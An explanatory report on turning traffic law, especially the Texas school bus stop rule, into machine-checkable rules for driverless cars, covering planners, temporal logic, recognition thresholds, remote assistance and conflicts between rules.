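# Rules for driverless cars, from stopping for school buses to defining safe driving

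## How a driverless car decides, and where a rule can enter

When a school bus stops on an American road to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side. Approaching vehicles must stop and stay stopped until the signals end. All 50 states have such a law, according to the federal road safety regulator, cited in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

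A driverless car has to obey the same law, but an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most of the field's vocabulary, defines an ADS as hardware and software able to perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It does not include choosing the destination. The school bus rule involves most of these parts, since the ADS has to detect the bus, recognise its signals, plan a stop, brake, and keep monitoring until the signals end.

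### From the sensors to the brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the vehicle technology company Mobileye, divides the work of an automated vehicle into three stages: sense, plan and act. East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, can illustrate these stages. It has two lanes each way, a turn lane, no divider and a 35 mph limit. A car approaches a school bus that has stopped on the far side of the street, facing it.

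Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, gives its cars three kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras add details that shape doesn't reveal, such as the colour of a lamp or the words on a sign. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The cars also use a detailed stored map. Cameras matter most for the school bus rule because lidar can find a large box in the far lane, but only an image shows that its lamps are red and lit.

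Recognition turns these measurements into objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs labelled objects. Merging over time matters because a single image can catch a flashing lamp during the dark part of its cycle. The rule depends on this stage for a few statements that are true or false at a given moment: this object is a school bus, its red lights are flashing, its stop arm is out. Logicians call such a statement a predicate. If the ADS gets one of them wrong, even a perfectly written rule will produce the wrong behaviour.

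The car next predicts where everyone else will be in the next few seconds. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that prediction models commonly assume other drivers obey the law. That assumption narrows the possibilities and is usually right, but it can fail badly. On East Oltorf Street on 12 January 2026, five vehicles with no reported automation passed a stopped bus during a single stop. Some researchers therefore train separate models to estimate whether a nearby driver is about to break a rule.

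The planner, a part of the ADS, then chooses among candidate trajectories for the next few seconds. A trajectory is a path with a speed at each moment along it. One candidate might hold 35 mph past the bus, another might brake gently to a halt well short of it, and a third might brake late and hard. The acting stage converts the chosen trajectory into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle then repeats with fresh sensor data.

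Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single neural networks, instead of separate components, to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Rules enter such a system mainly through its training.

Even where the stages are separate, a car with flawless sensors, computers and brakes can drive past a school bus because its decision logic permits it. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when everything operates without error. The school bus rule, like nearly all traffic rules, is a matter of nominal safety.

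### Four places for a rule

The most direct way to impose the rule is as a hard constraint, a condition that no accepted trajectory may violate. The planner discards every candidate trajectory that takes the car past the bus while the signals are on, however quick or comfortable.

Constraints suit rules that engineers can write as an inequality. Manas and colleagues' survey gives the example of a following distance, d ≥ d_min, where d is the gap to the vehicle ahead and d_min is the smallest gap allowed. Constraints can also apply one level higher, to whole manoeuvres. In one system they describe, when software detects a no-passing zone, it removes lane changes for overtaking from the planner's options.

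The second place a rule can enter is the planner's scoring. Each fault in a trajectory adds to its cost, a number the planner keeps as low as it can. The planner can therefore trade one fault against another, and it will break a rule if obeying it would result in a higher cost.

Suppose engineers set a penalty of one point for each second of delay and 30 points for passing a school bus with its signals on. If the bus takes 40 seconds to load, waiting adds 40 points and passing adds 30, so the planner passes. The engineers never wrote a rule telling the car to break the law to save 40 seconds, but their choice of 30 points had that effect. If they raise the penalty to 1,000 points, the planner waits, though in principle not for longer than 1,000 seconds.

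A constraint can rule out every available trajectory, which is a problem even for a rule about children, where a constraint otherwise looks clearly better than a cost. If the bus switches on its lights when the car is already too close to stop, every trajectory breaks the rule, and a planner with only the constraint cannot choose one. A planner that uses costs can always choose a trajectory, though not always a good one. This is why the survey separates rules that the planner must never break from "soft" rules, which it may break under certain conditions at a cost.

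Engineers can also leave the planner unchanged and check its finished plan. A monitor compares the planned trajectory with the rule before the car follows it. If the trajectory breaks the rule, the monitor rejects it or a safety supervisor steps in. Waymo has such a layer, which it describes as a hard backstop separate from the model that proposes trajectories. The layer tests each proposal against physical limits and traffic laws. Researchers have gone further and proved mathematically that a rule checker contains no mistakes, though according to the survey, lighter versions are the norm.

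How much protection such a check gives depends on the data it uses. Waymo said in 2025 that the objects and labels its foundation model produces make the validation possible. If the check relies on those labels alone, and the model wrongly labels a bus "signals off", neither the planner nor the check will catch the error. These descriptions are Waymo's own, and the company has not published enough detail to show how independent the check is of the planner.

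The last place a rule can enter is training, before the car reaches the road. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, and Waymo trains its driving model this way in simulation. A second model, the Critic, grades the driving, including whether it complies with the law. Training can penalise the driving model each time it passes a simulated school bus, until it rarely does. Training can also build rules into how a car recognises what it sees. The survey describes a traffic sign reader whose training penalised answers that contradicted logical rules about shape and colour. It was much more robust than ordinary networks to deliberately altered images, and performed about as well on normal ones.

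A penalty in training makes a car less likely to break a rule, but it doesn't forbid the car from breaking it on the road, and it leaves no line of code that an inspector could read. That is a reason to combine it with one of the other three ways to add a rule. Waymo does this by using training to shape what the model proposes and a validation layer to check the proposals. A later part of this report covers what happens to rules when a system learns nearly everything from data.

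### Why the rules have to come first

A driving instructor can tell a pupil to drive sensibly because the pupil already knows what a child is and why children near a bus are a worry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that people are taught to drive with instructions like "follow the car in front of you", never with metres to cover and accelerations to apply. The law relies on the same shared understanding. It requires reasonable care or a sufficient distance, and courts decide afterwards what that meant in a given case. German drivers have a rule of thumb that a sufficient distance in metres is half the speedometer reading, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. Researchers who translated the German legal requirement into logic drew on that formula and on court interpretations, because the law specifies no number.

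An automated driving system (ADS) has nobody in the driving seat to fill such gaps. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, a person still drives and supervises. At Level 3, the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4, the level Waymo claims for its cars, doesn't need that person. The ADS performs the whole driving task within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and must handle its own failures. When it cannot or should not continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The usual example is pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights on, but stopping in the lane can also count.

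Engineers have to decide in advance, in code or in training, everything a human driver would decide on the spot, and their decisions apply to the whole fleet. When Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 over their behaviour around school buses, a single software update covered 3,067 vehicles.

An experimental system in the survey uses a language model to interpret the text of the law as needed. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant law, and the model reasons that the car should stop. This approach is attractive for a car that crosses state lines. But such models can invent rules or misread exceptions, and according to the survey, there is no known way to verify them formally. Waymo, which uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes, finds models of this type too slow for real-time control. They may well help an ADS interpret a strange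 scene, but they do not yet remove the need to state the rule.

When a driverless vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, a person elsewhere can give the vehicle information or advice. SAE International calls this remote assistance. The ADS keeps driving throughout, whereas in remote driving the distant person brakes, steers or accelerates in real time.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer questions from the ADS but do not watch the cars continuously, and the ADS can use or reject their answers. Somebody must therefore also have specified in advance when the ADS should ask.

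People disagree about whether a remote agent who answers a car's question is doing some of the driving. The safety researcher Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, raises the case of an agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light. SAE's definition of the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects, which supports his suspicion that such an agent is partly driving. Yet one of SAE's examples of remote assistance is a person who identifies an object in the lane as an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. The standard distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by whether the person controls the car in real time, but a wrong answer about what is in the road can do harm in either case.

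*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, records that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals, received the answer "No" and drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hit. All seven companies that answered an inquiry by US Senator Edward J. Markey claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The companies also declined to disclose how often their cars need help.

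### The distance a stop takes

However well the rule is written, the car needs room to obey it. The distance it covers before standing still is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed when the signal appears, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration, the rate at which braking takes speed away. The first term is the distance the car travels at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance: the car takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2. Because v appears squared, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

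At East Oltorf Street's 35 mph limit, v is 15.6 metres per second. The table compares two human cases with an ADS whose delay is assumed to be 0.5 seconds, a figure not measured on any company's car.

| Case at 35 mph | Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Distance before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS, moderate braking | 0.5 | 3 | 7.8 | 40.8 | 49 |
| ADS, hard braking | 0.5 | 6 | 7.8 | 20.4 | 28 |
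| Slower end of normal human reactions | 1.5 | 3.4 | 23.5 | 35.9 | 59 |
| Driver assumed in road design | 2.5 | 3.4 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 75 |

The human delays come from FHWA, the US federal highway agency, which puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and assumes 2.5 for road design. The deceleration of 3.4 m/s² is the Texas design value. About 90 percent of drivers brake harder than that, according to the Texas transport department's *Stopping Sight Distance*, so the human totals are cautious.

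Remote assistance is too slow to help at this stage. A message to one of Waymo's overseas agents typically takes 250 milliseconds each way, so a car going 35 mph would travel 7.8 metres before it received an answer, even if the agent replied instantly. The ADS has to brake without waiting for an agent and send its question afterwards, as the car in Austin did.

If the red lights come on when the car is 35 metres away, moderate braking will not stop it in time, but a deceleration of about 4.5 m/s² will. At 20 metres it would need about 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver even on dry asphalt, so no trajectory satisfies the rule. "Stop for a school bus with flashing red lights" must therefore also specify the distance from which the duty applies and what the car should do when it is closer than that. Someone also has to decide how hard the car may brake. Braking harder stops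 the car further from the children, but it is rougher on the passengers and makes it more likely that the car behind will hit it.

The missing clause and the choice of braking force raise two questions. One is how to make a rule written for people exact enough for a machine to follow and for others to check. The other is what the rules together should achieve, and for whom.

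## Turning the school bus law into a rule a machine can check

Section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code* applies to a driver who approaches, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped on the road to let a student on or off. If the bus is operating its visual signal, the driver must stop before reaching it and may not proceed until the bus moves again, the bus driver signals to go, or the visual signal ends. A first offence brings a fine of $500 to $1,250.

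Drivers on a divided road need not stop for a bus on the other roadway. Under the statute, a road is divided if the two roadways are separated by a space where vehicles may not drive, a physical barrier, or a clearly indicated section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane alone does not count. East Oltorf Street has only a turn lane between its two directions, so an oncoming car has to stop. Drivers on a controlled-access highway also need not stop for a bus in a loading zone if pedestrians may not cross the road there.

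A legislature could instead excuse oncoming traffic on every road with two lanes each way. The oncoming car on East Oltorf Street would then have no duty to stop, even though the bus, lights and children were the same. A driverless car that crosses a state line therefore needs to know which state's version applies.

Section 545.066 does not mention amber lights. According to the law firm Reyes Law's *Texas School Bus Safety Laws*, they warn traffic that the bus is about to stop, while the red lights and stop arm mean that children are getting on or off. Texas DPS's *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018) explains "visual signal" as flashing red lights or a stop sign. On that reading, drivers don't have to stop for amber lights alone, but they must stop for red lights even if the stop arm is broken.

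### The terms that need definitions

For each term the statute leaves open, engineers have to write a test that software can apply. The definitions in the right-hand column below are examples, and other choices would be defensible.

| Term in the statute | What it leaves open | A possible definition |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | From how far away | Within a set distance of the bus and not yet level with it |
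| Stopped | Whether a bus creeping forward counts | Bus speed below 0.1 m/s for half a second |
| To receive or discharge a student | A purpose that no sensor can detect | Drop the condition and treat every stopped bus with signals on alike |
| Visual signal | A flashing lamp is dark for part of each cycle | Red lamp lit at some moment in the last second, or stop arm out |
| Before reaching | Which part of the bus, and with what margin | Front bumper at least 5 m short of the nearest part of the bus |
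| Proceed | Any movement, or only passing the bus | Any forward movement |
| Signaled by the bus driver | Which gestures count, and for how long | A recognised wave, remembered until that stop is over |
| Separate roadways | Which dividers qualify | A label in the stored map, assigned by the statute's test |

"Approaching" is the hardest of these to define because the right distance changes with speed and road surface. Alves and Schwammberger (2022) had the same problem with British junction rules in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*. They treat a car as "at the junction" once its distance from the junction is less than a constant, d_c, but do not give d_c a value because it depends on several factors.

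Some of the definitions are stricter than the law. Dropping the condition about students makes the car stop even for a bus whose driver has left the red lights on by mistake. The unnecessary stop delays the car a little, but guessing at the bus driver's purpose could put a child at risk.

### "Always" and "until"

Definitions fix what each term means at one moment, but the school bus rule concerns a sequence of events. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) gives a method for writing such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The first step is to split a rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes the required behaviour. The second is to add the negation of each exception to the premise, and the third is to break both halves into predicates.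 Every rule then has the form "always, if the premise holds, the conclusion must hold".

The premise of the school bus rule, called *duty* here, is that the bus has stopped, its signals are on, the car is approaching it, and the two are not on separate roadways. The rule needs three more predicates: *standing* (the car is at rest), *reached* (the car has come level with the bus) and *released* (one of the three events that allow the driver to proceed has occurred).

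The most obvious translation is "if the signals are on, stop":

always (duty → eventually standing)

"Always" means that the statement in brackets holds at every moment, and "eventually" means that its condition is true at that moment or later. The formula is much too weak. The Waymo car in Austin satisfied it by stopping for the bus, even though it then drove past the extended stop arms. A car that passes the bus at full speed and stops at a traffic light a kilometre later also satisfies it.

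The operator "until" can specify where the car has to stop. "A until B" means that B comes true at some point and that A holds at every moment before then. The duty to stop becomes:

always (duty → (not reached) until (standing or released))

The words "or released" cover a car that slows down early and arrives after the signals have ended. The statute does not seem to require that car to stop.

The duty to remain stopped needs a formula of its own:

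always (duty and standing → standing unless released)

"Unless" is a weaker form of "until". It requires the car to stay stopped until it is released, but does not require the release ever to come. If a bus broke down and its lights never stopped flashing, a car that waited behind it would violate a rule written with the ordinary "until".

| What the car does | Stops eventually | Stops before reaching the bus | Stays stopped until released |
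|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until the signals end | Met | Met | Met |
| Stops, then passes with the arms out | Met | Met | Broken |
| Passes without stopping, then halts at a traffic light | Met | Broken | Met |

The rule is not broken in the bottom right-hand cell, because a car that never stops short of the bus never triggers the duty to stay stopped. To allow for such cases when counting violations over time, Esterle and colleagues also divide the count by the time during which the premise was true. Otherwise, drivers would seem to obey a rule nearly always when it in fact rarely applied.

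These formulas can still give the wrong result when the bus driver waves the car on, because the wave lasts perhaps a second. If *released* becomes false again when the hand goes down while the signals are still on, the duty returns, and the monitor will report a driver who set off lawfully. The software has to remember the wave for the rest of that stop, which is why the table of definitions includes that condition.

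British stop signs require a similar structure. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, quote a formula in which the car must stay stopped until there is a safe gap in the traffic, and the gap must last until the car enters the junction. Without the second "until", the car could enter after the gap had closed.

Temporal logic can record that a safe gap exists but cannot describe it. Schwammberger and Alves therefore use a spatial logic that can express, for example, that there is free space directly in front of a car. But its road network has no pavements, and it represents a pedestrian as a fixed object that is either present or absent. The logic cannot express that a child on the kerb is about to run across to the bus, which is the danger the law is meant to prevent.

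### Putting a number on compliance

The formulas so far show only whether a rule is met or broken. Signal temporal logic, a related language for continuously measured quantities, also gives a number that is positive when the rule is met and negative when it is broken. The size of the number is the margin of safety or the extent of the violation.

A natural score for the school bus rule is the distance from the car's front bumper to the point it must not cross. If the car stops 6 metres before that point, the rule "always short of the bus while the signals are on" scores +6. If the car is 10 metres past the point when the signals end, the score is −10. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower score of its two parts, and "or" takes the higher.

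A planner can use such a score to rank trajectories with more margin higher. The scores of nearby vehicles also help predict which drivers are about to break a rule. According to the survey by Manas and colleagues, Gressenbuch and Althoff fed these scores into a neural network, and tests on motorway data showed better prediction of illegal lane changes.

A score measures only what the engineer chose to measure. A car that goes one metre too far at walking pace scores −1, and so does a car doing 35 mph that is one metre past the line when the signals end. If the rule also covers speed, the software must compare metres with metres per second, and someone has to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second.

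### Testing the rule on hard cases

Suppose the lights turn red when the car is 20 metres away at 35 mph. Based on the stopping distances worked out earlier, the car has too little room, so it breaks the formula whatever it does. The obvious fix is to apply the duty only if the car can still stop. An ADS braking hard from 35 mph would then have to stop only if it was at least 28 metres away when the lights turned red. Dutch law has such a clause for yellow traffic lights, where drivers must stop unless they are too close to do so reasonably.

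If the software checks that clause continuously, a car can escape the duty to stop by failing to brake. A car 40 metres from the bus must stop, but if it holds its speed for 0.8 seconds, it will be 27.5 metres away, unable to stop in time and no longer required to. The clause must therefore refer to the moment when the signals came on, and the software has to store whether the car could have stopped then.

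Even a car that cannot stop in time should not pass the bus at 35 mph, so the exemption needs a second rule requiring the car to brake as hard as is safe. It is better still for the car to respond to the amber lights. If it slows to about 21 mph by the time it is 20 metres away, it can stop with moderate braking whenever the red lights appear. A specification for a driverless car can require this, although Section 545.066 does not.

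If a lorry hides the bus's signals, the duty to stop still applies under Texas law, because it depends on whether the bus is operating its signal, not on whether the approaching driver can see it. The formula can therefore come out true or false, depending on the data the software uses. According to the NTSB, the bus in Austin carried cameras that film passing vehicles. A monitor using that film would report a violation, while a monitor inside the car, using only the car's own sensors, would report none. The car's version of the rule needs a third value besides true and false for when it cannot see the signals, and an instruction for what to do in that case.

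A car doesn't have to stop for a school bus on the far side of a median, but it has to classify the median correctly. A grass strip or a concrete barrier separates the roadways, while a turn lane does not. Painted hatching is less clear. It might qualify as a space where vehicles may not drive, but that depends on its legal status as much as its appearance. If a map-maker labels the hatching wrongly, every car that uses the map will make the same mistake there, even though the formula works correctly.

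### How sure the car has to be

Recognition software can only use a camera image to estimate the probability that a bus's signals are on. A rule that begins "if the signals are on" does not specify how high that probability must be. The threshold is part of the rule, because a car that treats the signals as on only at 90% probability will behave very differently from one that does so at 1%.

Decision theory gives a way to set it. Let p be the probability that the signals are on, C_miss the cost of driving past when they are, and C_false the cost of stopping when they are not. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false, because it is a mistake only if the signals are off. Driving on has an expected cost of p·C_miss. The car should stop when driving on would cost more:

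p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_false

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should then stop even when it calculates a 99.8% probability that the signals are off.

This can make the car stop for ordinary buses. A stopped city bus with its hazard lights on resembles a school bus, because it is large and flashing and people are getting off it. Suppose that one in 20 of the stopped buses a car meets is a school bus with its signals on, so that p is 5% before the car examines the lamps. To bring p below 0.1%, the image has to be about 53 times as likely to come from an ordinary bus as from a school bus showing its signals. A good recogniser may reach that ratio in clear daylight but fall short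 when the sun is behind the bus or the lamps are half hidden. If it falls short, the car will stop for a city bus while other traffic passes.

A needless stop can be dangerous, because the car behind may run into the stopped car. On a fast road, a miss might be only 100 times worse than a needless stop, which would raise the threshold for stopping to about 1%. The car can also slow down without stopping. Slowing down does little harm, so the car can begin at a lower probability and give the cameras time to collect better images.

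The same threshold applies to leaving: the car should stay until the probability that the signals are still on falls below 0.1%. If remote assistants are wrong once in 100 answers, a "No" like the mistaken one in Austin lowers that probability from 50% only to 1%, which is ten times the threshold.

All of this assumes that the recogniser's probabilities are accurate. When it gives a 0.1% probability that the signals are on, they should be on in one such case out of 1,000, and engineers need many thousands of labelled examples to check this. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes an alternative called conformal prediction, in which the software returns a set of possible labels that includes the true one at a chosen rate, such as 99.9% of the time. A car could stop whenever the set included "school bus, signals on". But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so the software could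 meet it while often leaving out the true label in the few images taken facing a low sun.

### What formalisation projects have achieved

Researchers have tried several of these techniques on real traffic codes, mostly with rules simpler to observe than the school bus law. Esterle and colleagues worked on German law for dual carriageways and excluded pedestrians, cyclists, vehicle lighting and limited visibility, so their work would not cover a school bus stop. They wrote six rules as formulas, on subjects such as safe distance and overtaking, and left right of way and lane selection for later.

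The researchers spent much of their work defining vague phrases. German law lets traffic on the right move faster than traffic on the left when traffic is dense, and they defined "dense" as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. The law also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster. A court had ruled that lorries must be at least 10 km/h faster, and the researchers used that figure for cars because they had found no other. They also found a contradiction while translating the law. Traffic already on a motorway has right of way over traffic joining it, but the zipper rule requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends, and the law does not specify which rule is the exception.

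Esterle and colleagues then converted the formulas into monitors and ran them on recordings of human drivers at one German and one Chinese merging point. About 1% of vehicles in the German recordings and more than 2% in the Chinese recordings broke the zipper rule. German drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time and Chinese drivers about 4%. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

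That last figure could mean that human drivers change lanes dangerously a quarter of the time, or that the formula is stricter than the law. It is impossible to tell which from the recordings because no judge has labelled them. The researchers consider a violation rate near 100% a probable sign of a faulty formula, and they list false alarms and missed violations as problems they still need to work on.

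Maierhofer and colleagues have translated more rules. According to the survey, they began with the rules for interstate driving in German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and later added traffic lights and right of way at urban intersections. They used metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators. Linear temporal logic can require an indicator signal before a lane change, but only the metric version can require it during the three seconds before. They needed help from legal experts to match the formulas to court decisions, as they did for the "sufficient" distance, and each new set of rules would require that slow work again.

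Language models might speed up this translation. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave five models the text of traffic rules and asked for formulas in metric temporal logic. They built a test set of 50 rules, mainly from German law and the Vienna Convention, with a correct translation for each. Each prompt contained two worked examples, which included step-by-step reasoning in only one of the two versions tested. They ran each rule five times and took the majority answer.

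| Model | Correct with step-by-step reasoning | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.91% | 43.75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.66% | 39.58% |
| StarCoder | 50.00% | 12.50% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.50% | 12.50% |
| Bloomz | 22.91% | 10.41% |

The best score corresponds to 35 correct translations out of 48, presumably the 50 rules minus the two used as examples. These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. The kind of mistake may matter more than the error rate. Every formula from GPT-4 was grammatical, so a syntax checker would have caught none of its mistakes. The most common fault was a wrong logical connective, such as "and" instead of "or".

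A single error of that kind would be serious in the school bus rule. Texas's public safety department describes the visual signal as red lights *or* a stop sign. If a model wrote "and" instead, the car would drive past a bus whose red lights were flashing but whose stop arm had jammed. The same mistake in the list of events that allow a car to proceed would keep it waiting until the signals had stopped, the bus had moved and the bus driver had waved. The researchers therefore present their system as an assistant to a human expert.

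They had also made the task somewhat easier beforehand. Where German law requires a speed at which the driver keeps constant control, they substituted the more concrete condition of a speed below a stated maximum. The 73% success rate is therefore for rules that people had already made much less vague.

### Words that logic cannot settle

Prakken argued in 2017 that logic cannot resolve some of this vagueness. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) discusses his study of Dutch traffic law, in which he acknowledges that most of the rules are concrete because road users have to coordinate quickly. Logicians also already have good tools for handling the law's exceptions and priorities. Bhuiyan, for instance, encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and permissions in which one rule can override another. He tested the system on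 simulated overtaking and had domain experts interpret the results.

Open terms are harder to formalize. Dutch drivers must keep right "as much as possible" and may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency. Above all, Dutch law forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or to impede traffic. This prohibition covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions, and it can override a specific rule when obeying that rule would be dangerous. A logical system cannot determine whether an action is dangerous, so somebody must decide that before the system can apply the prohibition.

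Lawyers fill such gaps by comparing a new case with old ones, and researchers have built software that does the same. Prakken doubted that this software would help a car, because the relevant Dutch decisions are few, varied and heavily dependent on the details of each accident. Much of the software was also designed to argue both sides of a case, while a car needs one reliable answer within a fraction of a second.

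Prakken suggested the most practical reply, which is that engineers do not need the full meaning of an open term, only a policy that keeps the car within it. Industry and government could agree on such policies as standards. Other researchers derive the missing numbers from human behaviour. According to the survey by Manas and colleagues, Yu and colleagues analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a vehicle typically drifts sideways before it interferes with others, and used that distance as a threshold. This method resembles how courts judge what is reasonable, but it would also copy any bad habit that most drivers share.

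A cautious policy works well where the law only requires caution. The school bus rule is largely of this kind. A car that stops early, leaves a wide margin and waits an extra second after the lights go out complies under almost any reading of "approaching", "reaching" or "actuated". A cautious policy fails where the law bans both danger and obstruction, as Dutch law does. Google once capped its test cars at 25 mph for safety on roads with a 35 mph limit, and Californian police stopped one of them because a queue had formed behind it. A recognition threshold of 0.1% causes the same problem, since every needless stop for a city bus holds up traffic.

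The October 2025 survey suggests that a complete machine-readable traffic code is still far off. Most projects cover only a subset of the rules, such as those for motorway driving or basic junctions. Manas and colleagues describe encoding even one jurisdiction's rules in full, and keeping them up to date, as daunting. Checking every combination of rules also becomes impractical as their number grows. They report one compromise, in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English and software converts them into formulas in a fixed, predictable way. That would avoid the risk of a language model making things up, but the experts would still have to choose the definitions.

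If a school bus breaks down with its red lights on and its driver out of sight, the strict policy is to wait, and the formula permits the car to wait for ever. Alves and Schwammberger identify the same problem with defective traffic lights and conclude that the car needs another rule or plan to fall back on.

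## What the car should do when two rules conflict

A fallback rule meant to prevent endless waiting can require a car to move when the school bus rule requires it to stay stopped. Suppose a school bus has stopped on a narrow street with cars parked along both kerbs. A driverless car coming the other way waits in its own lane, as the school bus rule requires, and an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind it. The bus blocks the other lane, so the ambulance cannot get past. The car can clear the way only by driving past the bus while children may be crossing. Some laws make exceptions for emergencies, but where none applies, the planner has to break one of the rules.

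### Adding up the costs

One way to decide is to add up penalties, as the planner did earlier when it compared its own delay with passing a bus. If driving past the bus adds 20 penalty points once, and blocking the ambulance adds 1 point per second, then blocking the ambulance for more than 20 seconds carries a larger penalty than passing the bus. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any company's software.

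With a sum, both duties always count, but every new term changes the existing trade-offs. If engineers later add a penalty of half a point per second for delaying the car's own passengers, the total penalty for waiting rises to 1.5 points per second. The car then passes the bus after about 13 seconds, even though the engineers didn't change the school bus rule.

Large weights can enforce an order of priority if each rule is either kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, gives each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it. Four rules ranked in order then have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. But if the penalty for delay grows with each second, a long enough wait can outweigh any fixed penalty for breaking the school bus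 rule.

Weighted sums remain popular because computers can minimise them quickly. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck. The planner sorts rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) whose weights differ by orders of magnitude. It plans three seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. Each plan took a median of 28 milliseconds to compute and at most 104. Under strict priority, the computer would have to solve the problem several times per plan, fixing the result for one tier before starting on the next.

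The researchers acknowledge that their weights only bias the planner towards the higher tiers, since a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a breach of safety. The planner also squares each breach before weighting it, so a breach one tenth the size receives one hundredth of the penalty, and very small breaches receive almost none. In 150 simulated scenes, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of that of the recorded human drivers, but compliance with the speed limit fell by 2.3 points and with the rule to stay on the drivable surface by 2.1.

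### Strict priority and its fault

Strict priority works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. If the school bus rule ranks above making way for ambulances, the planner first compares trajectories on the school bus rule alone. The car will therefore wait rather than pass the bus, however long the ambulance has been waiting. The ambulance rule matters only when trajectories tie on the bus rule. For example, if the car could wait either in the middle of its lane or close to the parked cars, the planner would choose the second because it leaves the ambulance more room.

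Now suppose there is a gap between the parked cars just ahead. The car could roll forward about a metre, pull in and let the ambulance through without reaching the bus. Under the definition suggested earlier, any forward movement counts as proceeding, so this breaks the school bus rule. A planner that gives that rule strict priority would block the ambulance indefinitely to avoid rolling forward one metre. It would also block the ambulance if the recogniser mistook a city bus with its hazard lights on for a school bus, even though the rule wouldn't apply.

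This fault gets worse when the rules involve probabilities. Almost every trajectory has some small chance of a collision, and hardly any two have exactly the same chance. If the top rule is to minimise that chance, the lower rules almost never affect the choice. The planner would delay the car by any amount to make a one-in-a-million risk slightly smaller.

### Tolerances

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, repairs this by giving each rule a tolerance. The planner scores a trajectory on each rule by its excess risk:

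excess = max(risk − tolerance, 0)

All trajectories within the tolerance score zero, so the car chooses between them using the next rule down. With a tolerance of one metre on forward movement, the car could make room for the ambulance.

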